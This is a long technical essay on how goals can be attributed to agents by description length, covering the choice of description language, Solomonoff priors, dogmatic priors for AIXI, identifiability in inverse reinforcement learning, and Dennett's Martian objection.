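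Like the telos margin, the ranking has to include the bits needed to pick out the actual policy from all the optimal ones, because otherwise the doom environment would rank first for nearly every system. In the earlier example of a 100 × 100 grid, the shortest program for the policy took 1,014 bits. Nearly all of these bits have to be added to the description of the doom environment, and the description of the testing environment already contains them. "Reach this cell, which may disappear at any step" takes 14 bits for the cell, perhaps a few dozen for the rest, and some more to settle ties between equally short routes. The ordinary goal therefore ranks well ahead of both, partly because permissibility assumes an optimal planner without counting the bits needed to describe it.

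McGregor and colleagues recognize the problem but don't consider this solution. They say their framework lacks a crucial part, a way to tell which attributions are better or more natural, and they suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of decisions made with limited resources. Kosoy's measure uses a similar idea, since it counts the computation a policy needs. Neither Biehl and Virgo nor Rajcic and Søgaard propose a ranking by simplicity.

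Dennett comes closer, since he notes that some descriptions of a pattern are more efficient than others, but he doesn't say that only the pattern with the shortest description is real. Tyler Millhouse has proposed a stricter, graded criterion. According to the website Geometry Matters, he argues that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less likely the pattern is to be real. Applied to goals, this criterion would count against the testing environment, because its interpretation includes a whole policy.

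Ranking attributions by simplicity would still not decide between some of them. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Kolmogorov complexity can't either, because it depends only on the shortest program for what the two beliefs have in common.

A pluralist can accept the ranking but deny that the top-ranked goal is the system's one true goal. The ranking identifies the shortest complete description, while the dog's neighbor wanted a quick way to decide about the gate. After 100 observations, the neighbor's description and the owner's differ in length by half a bit, and anyone who insists on a unique answer also has to explain why so small a difference should determine what the dog wants.

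## Does the choice of description language decide the answer?

The neighbor's and the owner's accounts of the dog differ by half a bit in one description language, but another language could make either account 50 bits shorter than the other. Any rule that picks the goal with the shortest description is therefore open to the objection that it only moves the observer's choice of goal into her choice of language.

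Suppose a system keeps heading for red cells during its first 50 steps. Its goal may be "reach red" or "reach red until step 50, then blue". In language A, which has basic words for red and blue, "reach red" takes 10 bits and the switching goal takes 40.

Language B instead has the basic words "rue" and "bled", which work like Goodman's "grue". "Rue" means red up to step 50 and blue afterwards, and "bled" means blue up to step 50 and red afterwards. In B, the switching goal is "reach rue", which takes 10 bits. The goal of reaching red becomes "reach rue until step 50, then bled", which takes 40 bits.

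| Basic color words | "Reach red" | "Reach red until step 50, then blue" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: red, blue | 10 bits | 40 bits | a billion to 1 for red |
| B: rue, bled | 40 bits | 10 bits | a billion to 1 for the switch |
| C: all four | 11 bits | 11 bits | even |

Thirty bits correspond to odds of about a billion to one (2³⁰). Both goals predict the same moves up to step 50, so nothing the observer has seen changes these odds. At step 51, an observer who uses A confidently expects the system to head for red, and one who uses B is just as confident that it will head for blue. Language C has twice as many color words, so each word takes one more bit, and simplicity favors neither goal. Lewis would reject B because rue is less natural than red, but counting bits gives no reason to reject it.

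### How large a gap survives a change of language

The invariance theorem allows this reversal. Let a be the length of an interpreter for B written in A, and b the length of an interpreter for A written in B. Suppose that goal y is g bits longer than goal x in A. In B, the length of y is at least K_A(y) − a, and the length of x is at most K_A(x) + b. The gap in B is therefore at least

g − (a + b).

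The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap g is larger than the combined length of the two interpreters. In the color example, defining the other language's words takes about 30 bits in each direction, so a 30-bit gap can become a 30-bit gap in the opposite direction. With a gap of more than 60 bits, the ranking would have stayed the same. For general-purpose languages with interpreters of 3,000 and 2,000 bits, only a gap above 5,000 bits guarantees the ranking. Many goals have descriptions shorter than that, and even the rules of chess take only a few thousand bits.

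The interpreters can also be arbitrarily long. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string of a million random bits, whose shortest program on an ordinary machine is almost certainly about a million bits long. It then describes a rigged machine that prints this string when its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The rigged machine is still universal and adds at most one bit to the complexity of any other object, but it reduces the random string's complexity to one bit.

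The same trick works for goals. In the 100-cell grid, the behavior-copying goal was a 200-bit list of rewarded moves, and "reach the marked cell" took seven bits. If the digit 0 stands for that list and every other description starts with a 1, the behavior-copying goal takes one bit and "reach the marked cell" takes eight. The behavior-copying goal is now seven bits shorter, whereas before it was 193 bits longer.

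As with Grünwald's coin tosses, an observer can rule out this kind of tailoring by fixing the language before she watches the system, but she still has to decide which language to fix.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller looked for a mathematical reason to prefer the ordinary machine to the rigged one. He noticed that the rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single extra digit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra digits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that are hard to imitate.

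To turn this into a measure, he has machines simulate each other at random. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it treats the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one. For example, the rigged machine behaves like the ordinary one after reading a 1. Each further random bit can lead to another machine, and bits that would lead to a machine that isn't universal are excluded. If the share of time this random walk spent at each machine converged, that share would be a natural weight for the machine. One could then average the probability of a string, or of a goal, over all machines without choosing any of them.

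Müller proves that the walk does not settle into a stable distribution over machines. He constructs an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits, turns into a fixed ordinary machine if all of them are 0, and otherwise turns into the next machine in the chain. The chance of moving along the chain is therefore 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂, 7/8 at M₃, and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of following the chain forever. The long-run share of time at each machine goes to zero, so these shares cannot serve as weights for an average.

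Some smaller sets of machines do have stable weights. In one of Müller's examples, a certain word in the input resets every machine in the set to the same fixed machine, but someone has to choose that word and that machine.

He also gives a more general reason for the failure. Suppose we have a set of machines with stable weights, and we swap two outputs on all of them, such as the codes for "reach red" and for the switching goal. The machines still imitate each other in the same way, so their weights stay the same, but the two goals exchange probabilities. We therefore can't tell from how the machines imitate each other which of the two sets is the natural one. Including every possible renaming to be neutral doesn't work either, because each string would then have the same probability as infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities add up to more than 1.

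Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the additive constant must fail. He proves this for his own method and argues by analogy that it holds for others. I expect the argument to hold for any standard based only on the machines, but it doesn't apply to one that also depends on what the strings describe, as Lewis's does.

Another proposal is to judge machines by an independent standard of simplicity. Marcus Hutter suggested accepting only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine, and one could also require a short interpreter in the other direction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. Choosing the universal machine with the fewest parts also requires someone to decide which kind of part to count, since a Turing machine has states and symbols while a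 circuit has gates and wires.

### Languages fitted to people

Psychologists can try to measure the description language that people think in. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues have used experiments on concept learning to infer which basic operations human thought uses. They model people as learners who prefer concepts with short descriptions, then look for the language in which the model best predicts how people learn.

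How quickly people learn different concepts can reveal their description language, because a concept with a longer description needs more evidence. If each extra bit halves a concept's prior probability, a learner won't favor a concept 30 bits longer than its rival until the examples are more than 2³⁰ times as likely under the longer one. If people learn "red" after a few examples but take very long to learn "red until step 50, then blue", that is evidence that their language is more like A than B.

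With a fitted language, an individual observer can no longer add a word because it suits her favorite goal. The language should also be a good guide to which goals people will find natural to attribute. It is less clear why a dog's goals should be short in a language fitted to humans. If someone could fit a language to dogs, a goal about foxes might take far fewer than 73 bits in it. The proposal works best for predicting what a person would say about the system, and it gives much less support to claims about what the system wants.

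### Solomonoff's prior and Occam's razor

Some advocates of Solomonoff's prior hold that it justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. The prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and theorems guarantee its success at prediction. This would answer critics of simplicity if the success came from the preference for shorter programs. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) restates this argument in Bayesian terms and concludes that it cannot justify the razor.

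One of the guarantees shows the difficulty. An observer makes predictions with a mixture in which hypothesis i has weight w(i). Her total loss is the number of bits she needs to encode what actually happens. As Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains, this loss exceeds the loss of someone who used hypothesis i from the start by at most

−log₂ w(i) bits,

whatever the data are. The averages over devices and over goals that Orseau and colleagues use obey the same bound.

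The bound requires only that w(i) is positive, so an observer who gave longer programs more weight than some shorter ones would have a guarantee of the same form. In the color example, an observer who uses A loses at most 10 bits if the system's goal is to reach red, and at most 40 if the system switches. These limits are reversed for an observer who uses B. The theorem applies equally to both observers, so it gives neither a reason to change languages.

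Sterkenburg thinks an assumption of effectiveness, rather than a preference for simplicity, sets Solomonoff's approach apart. Roughly, the assumption is that the hypotheses worth considering are ones a computer could work with. He points out that this is a restriction like any other, since we can't rule out in advance that nature produces sequences no program could. In goal attribution, the assumption excludes very little that an observer would want to exclude, because if a policy is computable, so is the goal that copies it.

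No computer can run the full mixture over computable hypotheses. Sterkenburg traces the reason to Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable method of predicting binary digits, a program can generate a sequence in which each digit is one that the method gave a probability of at most 1/2. The method loses at least one bit on every digit and never learns the pattern. Therefore, no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

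Defenders answer the worry about language by pointing out that observers who start with Solomonoff priors for different machines will come to agree in their predictions as the data accumulate. To the worry that nobody can compute these priors, they reply that there are computable approximations. But different computable approximations don't always converge, so the first answer doesn't carry over to them. An observer who actually has to attribute a goal can use only an approximation, and so has no general assurance that the choice of language will stop mattering.

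### What a bad machine does to an agent

A bad choice of machine does limited damage to predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that when Solomonoff's prior predicts a computable sequence, the sequence's complexity limits the number of errors, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number. AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a universal prior, has no such guarantee.

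Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and scale rewards so that the value of a policy always lies between 0 and 1. The prior assigns a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π but permanently stops giving rewards once the agent departs from it. It assigns a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number, to an ordinary universal mixture.

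If ε is 0.01, the odds in favor of the punishing environment are 100 to 1. They stay at 100 to 1 while the agent follows π, because both possibilities predict the same observations until it departs. Departing earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most 1/101, just under 0.01. AIXI will therefore follow π as long as π's expected reward is above 0.01. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, π predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly. AIXI follows it and earns an average of 1/3, less than it would get by guessing at random.

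The data reveal a predictor's mistakes even if its prior is bad, because they arrive whatever it predicts. AIXI, however, would have to depart from the policy π to discover that doing so isn't punished, and under its prior, departing has a lower expected reward than following π.

The punishing environment is a version of the behavior-copying goal in which the system's behavior is written into the agent's beliefs instead of its goal. An observer can interpret an idle system as AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which wants as much reward as possible but stays idle because it fears punishment. Describing that fear takes extra bits in an ordinary language but almost none in a language built around the dogmatic prior.

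Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Every program for the machine behind this prior starts with m digits that scramble the agent's actions before they affect anything. Averaged over all scramblings, the agent's perceptions don't depend on its actions, so every policy is optimal for any goal that concerns only those perceptions. An observer who attributes this prior to a system can't learn from its first m actions which of these goals it has.

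Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural. Requiring short interpreters in both directions would exclude the indifference machine if m is large, because it needs m extra bits to imitate the reference machine. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude, because it needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the reference machine if ε is 0.001. An interpreter in the other direction has to describe the reference machine, π and ε, and a policy such as "do nothing" adds very little to its length. Two languages with short interpreters for each other can therefore make AIXI behave very differently.

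The same constructions undermine Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by the reward it earns across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI gets the highest score when it and the measure use the same machine, but its score can be close to the minimum when the machines are badly matched.

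### What a constant secures at finite values

Kosoy contrasts this measure with her own, a policy's goal-directed intelligence g, which she says changes by at most a constant when the machine changes, just as Kolmogorov complexity does. In the version without computing time, g compares the complexity of policies with the complexity of the goal plus a term for the beliefs. Each complexity changes by at most the length of an interpreter. The term for the beliefs needs a separate argument, because a divergence from the universal prior isn't guaranteed to change by only a constant when that prior changes.

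If her claim is right, one verdict doesn't depend on the choice of machine, because a policy with infinite g on one machine has infinite g on all of them. But any policy a computer could imitate has a finite g, and a constant can be larger than any given finite number.

If the interpreters are 3,000 and 2,000 bits long, switching languages could change g by up to 5,000 bits through the complexities alone. Most of a g of 50,000 bits would remain after the switch, but a g of 700 bits might disappear.

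A rigged language can hide a goal completely. If it assigns a one-digit program to a strong chess player's policy, the policy's complexity is one bit. The policy is itself among those that do as well as it does, so g can't be above one bit for any goal.

A rigged language can also make a system appear to have a goal. Suppose the digit 0 stands for "be rewarded for going left", and every other program must start with a thousand 1s. This language is still universal. Every policy takes at least 1,000 bits, including "always go left", while the goal takes only one bit. If the system's beliefs match the universal prior, "always go left" gets a g of at least 999 bits. In an ordinary language, its g would be close to zero.

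Both languages are absurd, and Kosoy could reasonably reject them, but she would then be relying on a judgment about which languages are reasonable, as Armstrong and Mindermann do when they require a c-reasonable language with a small c. Her measure still has an advantage over Legg and Hutter's. For two fixed languages, there is some level of g above which a policy must count as goal-directed under both, whereas the range of a score between 0 and 1 is too small to contain such a level.

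### What moving the choice achieves

Relying on simplicity does move the observer's choice into the language, but it also makes that choice easier to question. If she just declares that a system wants to reach red until step 50 and then blue, others can only disagree. If she derives this goal from language B, they can see that "rue" is a basic word in it and ask why.

She also has to use the same language for other systems. Suppose she starts with A and may define new words, provided she counts the bits in the definitions. Defining "rue" takes 30 bits and shortens the switching goal from 40 bits to 10. For a single system she gains nothing, because the total is still 40. If she studies 20 systems that all switch from red to blue at step 50, the total falls from 800 bits to 230, including the definition. This rule therefore favors words that describe many systems over words invented to fit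 one. The result still depends on starting with A, but someone who thinks A is a bad place to start can repeat the calculation with another language and see whether the ranking changes.

Whether the choice of language changes the answer depends mainly on how much the candidate goals differ in description length. In the 100-cell grid, the behavior-copying goal was 193 bits longer than "reach the marked cell". To reverse that ranking, a new language needs interpreters that total at least 193 bits, so adding or removing a few ordinary words won't reverse it. A change of language could more easily affect the ranking for the chess player who supposedly wants to lose, because reversing a goal and its planner took only eight extra bits in the path-finding example. An observer who finds a gap that small should report a tie.

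## Does the influence of the prior fade as behavior accumulates?

If an observer's prior puts one goal 30 bits behind another, that gap may soon close, because each action the system takes can favor one goal over the other. Whether it closes, and how fast, depends on what the two explanations predict.

### Goals that predict different moves

Take the goals "reach red" and "reach red until step 50, then blue", and an observer whose language makes the switching goal 30 bits longer. Suppose there are four possible moves, and the system takes the best one for its goal with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 1/30. After step 50, the two goals often recommend different moves. The best move towards blue is then 27 times as probable under the switching goal as under the red one, so it gives log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, of evidence for the switch. The best move towards red gives 4.75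 bits against it. The remaining two moves are equally probable under both goals and give no evidence. If the system really did switch, each step at which the goals disagree gives on average

(0.9 − 1/30) × 4.75 ≈ 4.1 bits.

Eight such steps give about 33 bits, which is enough to overcome the gap. But the system's mistakes make the outcome partly random, so eight steps have a 69 percent chance of being enough and twelve have a 98 percent chance.

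| Error rate | Average evidence per disagreement (bits) | Disagreements needed for 30 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 8 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 18 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 57 |
| 75% | 0 | no number is enough |

Steps at which two goals predict the same action don't change the odds between them, however many there are. After a million steps towards red, the observer can still describe a goal that switches to blue at step two million, and the odds of that goal against "reach red" are the same as before the first step.

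But the prior weights of all the switching goals add up to at most 1, so the combined weight of those that switch after step N shrinks towards zero as N grows. If she gave "reach red" any positive weight and the system keeps heading for red, she will eventually be confident that no switch is coming, though her language affects how long this takes.

### The most that a bad prior can cost

The bound on mixtures given earlier implies that an observer who averages over many goals needs at most log₂(1/w) more bits to encode the record than someone who knew the right goal from the start, where w is that goal's prior weight. For a 40-bit goal, the limit is 40 bits in total, or an average of 0.04 bits per step over 1,000 steps and 0.00004 bits per step over a million.

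The bound also limits how often she can predict badly. If g is the true goal, her expected extra loss is never negative at any step and totals at most 40 bits, so it can exceed a tenth of a bit at no more than 400 steps. But those steps can come at any time. An observer who expects the system to keep heading for red predicts very well for 50 steps, then loses about 30 bits over the next few.

Orseau and colleagues conclude from the same bound that "the subjective prior bias quickly vanishes with evidence". This is right for predictions, although "quickly" overstates the speed if the true explanation takes a million bits to state.

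### Explanations that predict the same moves

If two explanations give every move the same probability, observing more moves doesn't change the odds between them. In an earlier example, the chess player who wants to win and the one who wants to lose but plans perversely were eight bits apart, which gives odds of 256 to 1. Those odds stay the same however many games we observe. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that if two reward functions lead to the same policy, the data have the same distribution under both, so no method of estimation can tell them apart.

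The zero reward is compatible with any behavior, as Amin and Singh point out, but behavior can still provide evidence against it. If an observer assumes that an indifferent system picks among four moves at random, she gives each observed move a probability of 1/4. A system that pursues a real goal with a 10 percent error rate then provides about 1.4 bits of evidence against indifference per step. The zero reward can fit the behavior as well as the real goal does only if she pairs it with a planner that makes exactly the observed choices, which is one of the degenerate pairs.

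For some planners, researchers have also worked out exactly how much a single environment leaves undetermined about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that earns a bonus for unpredictable choices, and assume the observer knows the size of the bonus. In a grid with 100 cells and four moves, there are 400 unknown rewards, one for each move in each cell. The probabilities of the moves in a cell add up to 1, so the whole policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. The other 100 are the long-run values of the cells, which the observer can choose freely. Each choice gives exactly one reward function that fits the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general sets of states and actions, where the reward can also vary freely in situations that have no chance of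 arising.

### What other environments can reveal

In a single environment, a choice reflects both the immediate reward and the value of what follows, which makes the two hard to separate. Suppose a student studies on 88 percent of evenings and rests on the others. If she follows a softmax rule of known strength, we can infer from these odds that studying is worth about two points more to her than resting. She might enjoy studying and not care about her exam, or she might dislike studying by three points and value its effect on the exam at five. If a lottery decided who passed instead, her choice would no longer affect the exam and would reflect only how much she enjoys studying. If she then studied on just 5 percent of evenings, we could infer that she dislikes studying by about three points and that its effect on the exam had been worth about five.

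Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. Two policies for the same reward, from environments with different transition probabilities or discount rates, determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough that no change to the cell values in one could be offset by a change to those in the other. In the 100-cell grid, this condition gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, so it usually holds if the moves have sufficiently varied effects. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the exception, in which the reward stays ambiguous because an adjustment that leaves the policy unchanged in the first environment and another that leaves it unchanged in the second produce the same altered reward. Cao and colleagues also warn that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors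 in the reward if the equations are poorly conditioned.

A second environment can also show the observer that the planner she assumed is wrong. Data from a single environment can't do this, because nearly every policy has some reward that fits it. With two environments, there may be no single reward that fits both policies.

Amin and Singh assume instead that the agent is always optimal and that rewards depend only on the state. Their experimenter can rebuild the environment at will. She first lets the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, to learn which it prefers. She can test many pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. She finds the worst state in the same way. She then offers the agent a choice between staying where it is and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until it is nearly indifferent.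 For 100 states, each of the three stages takes about seven experiments, and these 21 place every reward within 1 percent of the range from worst to best. The experiments cannot determine the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them, and they cannot rule out that the reward is zero in every state.

An experimenter who can only move the walls of a maze learns more slowly, but she still does much better than one who uses a single maze. Amin and Singh simulated a 10 × 10 grid in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze still averaged an error of more than 5 on the cell it misjudged most.

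Predicting behavior in one environment from observations in another is much less reliable. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp half of the time. One candidate reward gives 1 point whatever happens. Another gives 1,001 points if the lamp lights and −999 if it doesn't. Both average 1 point a pull, so they predict the same behavior. With a new lever that lights the lamp 49 percent of the time, the first reward still averages 1 point, but the second averages −19.

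According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the inferred reward can give actions any expected values at all wherever the transition probabilities change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that changing these probabilities in a single state can produce the largest error possible under their measure, as can almost any change in the discount rate. In the original environment, ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the agent is noisily rational, because all the rewards that fit its behavior rank every policy in the same order.

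The influence of a simplicity prior doesn't fade here. The reward with 1,001 and −999 takes more bits to state than the reward of 1, and no number of pulls of the old lever changes the odds between them. The prior alone determines what the observer expects from the new lever. Amin and Singh, and Cao and colleagues, avoid the problem by assuming that the reward for an action doesn't depend on its outcome, which itself restricts the possible goals.

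Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly relaxes the assumption that the person acts optimally. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the set of rewards that fit an expert who falls short of the optimum by an amount within a known range. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared level of imperfection. The set of rewards that fit all of them can only shrink as data come in. In one of their results, if the demonstrators cover enough situations, this set approaches the one a perfect demonstrator would leave, even when none of them is close to perfect. Somebody still has to declare the levels of imperfection, which is hard to do when the person's goal is unknown.

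The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same kinds of cell in different layouts. Feedback in the first grid identifies a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback in the second leaves an ambiguity that matters in the first.

| Source | Assumption about the system | What the observer sees | What stays open |
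|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Always optimal | Environments of her choice | Scale, constant, zero reward |
| Cao and colleagues | Noisily rational, with known noise | Two sufficiently different environments | Constant |
| Skalse and Abate | Optimal or noisily rational | One environment | Behavior under changed transitions |
| Kim and colleagues | Imperfect to a declared degree | Several demonstrators | A shrinking set of rewards |

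Some of these assumptions are strong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that following the softmax rule perfectly would require knowing the exact value of every action, which doesn't suit a model of people with limited abilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also describes rational expectations as a strong assumption. Under rational expectations, people have correct beliefs about what their actions lead to. The same survey reports that experts' discount factors can be identified along with their rewards by watching experts with different planning horizons.

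An observer doesn't always need to identify a unique reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the data determine any quantity that is the same under every reward that fits them. But these results all restrict the planner, so they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. The perverse chess player makes the same moves as the ordinary one in every environment, so observing more behavior doesn't change the eight-bit difference between them.

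### Agent or device under universal priors

Under universal priors, which include every computable device and goal, a long record of behavior does not settle whether a system is an agent or a device, even though the two descriptions can predict different moves. Orseau and colleagues point out that a device can imitate any agent for a bounded number of extra bits. An agent can also have the goal of copying a given behavior. The argument below combines these two points. It is derived from the definitions of Orseau and colleagues but does not appear in their paper.

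Let a be the length of a program that takes a goal, works out the best action and returns it. Putting this program in front of a goal gives a device that acts exactly as a pursuer of that goal would. The device mixture therefore contains a copy of every term in the agent mixture, with its weight reduced by a factor of 2ᵃ:

M_d ≥ 2⁻ᵃ × M_g.

Let b be the length of a wrapper that turns any device into the goal of doing what that device does. By the same reasoning,

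M_g ≥ 2⁻ᵇ × M_d.

Together these confine the Bayes factor to a fixed range, however long the record:

2⁻ᵇ ≤ M_g / M_d ≤ 2ᵃ.

If the planner takes 1,000 bits and the wrapper 50, no record can provide more than 1,000 bits of evidence for agency or more than 50 against it. An observer who starts with odds of 2⁶⁰ to 1 in favor of agency will never conclude that the system is a device, however long she watches it follow walls.

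A bounded Bayes factor can still be enormous, so its limit matters. If all the candidates are deterministic, the probability each mixture assigns to the record is the total prior weight of its candidates that fit the record so far. As the record grows, this total falls towards the weight of the candidates that will always fit. The Bayes factor therefore converges to the prior weight of the goals that produce the behavior, divided by the prior weight of the devices that produce it. If one short goal and one short device dominate these sums and the goal is 40 bits shorter, the factor ends up near 2⁴⁰. By then the behavior is known, but the choice between agent and device depends on a difference in description length, which could change in another description language.

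The derivation requires the planner to be a program that always finishes, so the environment must be computable, the goals must always return a value, and the search must end. AIXI doesn't meet this condition, so the upper limit does not cover the universal agent that Orseau and colleagues propose.

The agent class must also give some weight to agents that never err. Orseau and colleagues average over all error rates, which gives a flawless run of T steps a probability of only 1/(T + 1). The lower limit then becomes 2⁻ᵇ/(T + 1), so the evidence against agency can keep growing, though only by about 10 bits over the first 1,000 steps and 20 over the first million. If the goal is fixed, averaging over a finite list of error rates that includes zero would restore a constant limit. With 50 equally weighted rates, the number Orseau and colleagues use for switching goals, this averaging would add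 at most 5.6 bits to the possible evidence against agency. Their switching prior doesn't have a constant limit, because it can add as much as log₂(T + 1) bits even when the goal never changes.

If the devices can behave randomly, agents that take one best action with occasional errors can't copy them all, but agents that follow a softmax rule can, with goals built from the logarithms of the devices' probabilities. Finally, the weights must depend on length alone. The speed prior also penalizes running time, so if the planner's search takes longer as the history grows, *a* is no longer a constant.

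The bound does not apply to restricted classes of goals. In the gridworld experiment, none of the four balloon goals reproduces the behavior of a triangle that runs in circles. Each time the number of steps the triangle has circled doubles, the device description grows by at most 12 bits, while the agent description roughly doubles in length. The odds against agency therefore grow without limit. We would hope for this from evidence, but it depends on the observer having given every circling goal a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise.

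### Agreement about predictions and agreement about goals

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about what they called the merging of opinions. If two observers watch the same record, and neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, then with probability 1 their predictions about the entire future converge. The observers who use the two color languages meet this condition if both give positive weight to the same goals. They will then end up expecting the same moves, even though they start a billion to one apart in opposite directions.

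The theorem covers only observable behavior. Suppose one observer thinks it 90 percent likely that a chess player wants to win, another thinks it 10 percent likely, and both consider the perverse loser to be the only alternative. Both hypotheses predict the same moves, so the observers agree in their predictions throughout the game and still hold their original 90 and 10 percent estimates at the end. Opinions about a goal merge only if an infinitely long record of behavior would determine the goal.

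Likewise, if two observers compare agents and devices using the same mixtures, but one starts with odds for agency 1,000 times as high as the other's, her odds will always be 1,000 times as high. With restricted classes, this difference often stops mattering because the Bayes factor grows until both observers are practically certain. With universal classes, it can leave one observer permanently favoring an agent and the other a device.

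Merging also concerns only the future that the observers expect to watch. Two people who agree about every pull of the old lever can disagree about the new one. A disagreement about goals that doesn't affect their predictions today may therefore lead them to predict different behavior once the environment changes.

### When the true explanation is not a candidate

So far, the observer's list has included the right explanation. When it doesn't, her odds can still become extreme. Suppose an animal wants food and shade about equally, and the observer considers only "it wants food" and "it wants shade". Over 100 steps at which the best moves toward food and shade differ, the animal heads for food 55 times and shade 45 times. With an unknown error rate and four possible moves, the formula for the deviation term gives odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, that it wants food. After 1,000 steps in the same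 proportions, the odds are 3¹⁰⁰ to 1.

Comparing the description with a literal record doesn't reveal the problem. The food goal leaves a deviation term of about 174 bits, and the record takes 200, so the goal seems justified if it can be stated in fewer than about 26 bits. The observer discovers her mistake only if she thinks of another hypothesis, such as "It goes for one or the other at random." That hypothesis takes one bit per step, or 100 bits in total, plus the bits needed to state it.

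The observer's model of the planner can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate work out when an observer who assumes a softmax rule will still infer a reward with the right optimal actions, even though the person follows some other rule. If the person gives every action some probability, the actions she takes most often must always be the ones that are best for her, but her errors can otherwise follow any pattern. The habit of wrongly turning left beside walls breaks this condition, and a longer record of it only makes the observer more certain of the wrong reward.

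## Does a compressing goal matter once the mechanism is known?

A longer record of behavior doesn't always settle which goal a system has, so an observer might prefer to read the system's program. But if she can do that, she no longer seems to need to attribute a goal to it, because she can run the program on any inputs and see how the system responds.

To put the objection exactly, let q be the system's program, x the inputs it receives and y its outputs. The conditional complexity K(y | x, q) is the length of the shortest program that prints y for a reader who already has x and q. One such program is the instruction "run q on x and print the result", so

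K(y | x, q) ≤ c,

where c is the length of that instruction. It is the same for every system and every length of record. No description is shorter than zero bits, so for this reader a goal can save at most c bits.

Suppose c is 50 bits, and a system with four possible moves departs from its goal 50 times in 1,000 steps. A literal record of the moves takes 2,000 bits, while a seven-bit goal plus its deviation term takes about 380. A reader who has the program needs only the 50 bits of c, which also cover the departures. If the program uses random numbers, the reader needs their outcomes too. But q gives the exact probabilities of those outcomes, and on average no code is shorter than one that matches the true probabilities.

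Knowing the program q also shortens the descriptions of contrived goals. A goal that copies a policy's behavior can normally be as long as the policy itself. A reader who has q can shorten it to "reward whatever q does", so its length no longer counts much against it.

### Martians who need no goals

Robert Nozick put a similar objection to Dennett, who discusses it in *True Believers*. In Nozick's example, Martians find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by tracking every particle on Wall Street, without supposing that any broker wants anything. If goals are only a shortcut for observers who can't make such predictions from physics, then people have goals from our point of view but not from the Martians'.

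Dennett had already refused to count his lectern as a believer. Everyone knows beforehand that it will stay put, so saying that it wants to stay at the center of the civilized world adds nothing to that prediction. Attributing desires to people would likewise add nothing to the Martians' predictions, because they already know what every person will do.

Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real, objective pattern. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors without seeing that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market.

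Dennett then has a Martian compete with a human. Both hear Mrs. Gardner say on the telephone that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to calculate, among much else, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision.

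The example shows that the objection assumes all the inputs x are already known. Suppose the driver passes 20 junctions, at each of which one of two roads may be blocked. Tracing his route requires 20 bits of information about the roads, but predicting his arrival from his goal requires none of them. A Martian who knew the driver's program and the odds of each blockage could also predict the arrival without those bits, by running the program on all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations and finding that nearly all of them end with his arrival. Knowing the goal therefore saves measurement or calculation, but it adds nothing that the Martian couldn't work out.

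The conditional bound is less damaging to Dennett's view than it looks. It shows that a goal is not something added to the mechanism, but it leaves open whether having a goal is a property that some mechanisms have and others lack. Primality is a similar case. Whether a number is prime follows from its digits, so saying that it is prime adds almost no information for someone who has the digits and enough time, but its primality is still a fact about the number.

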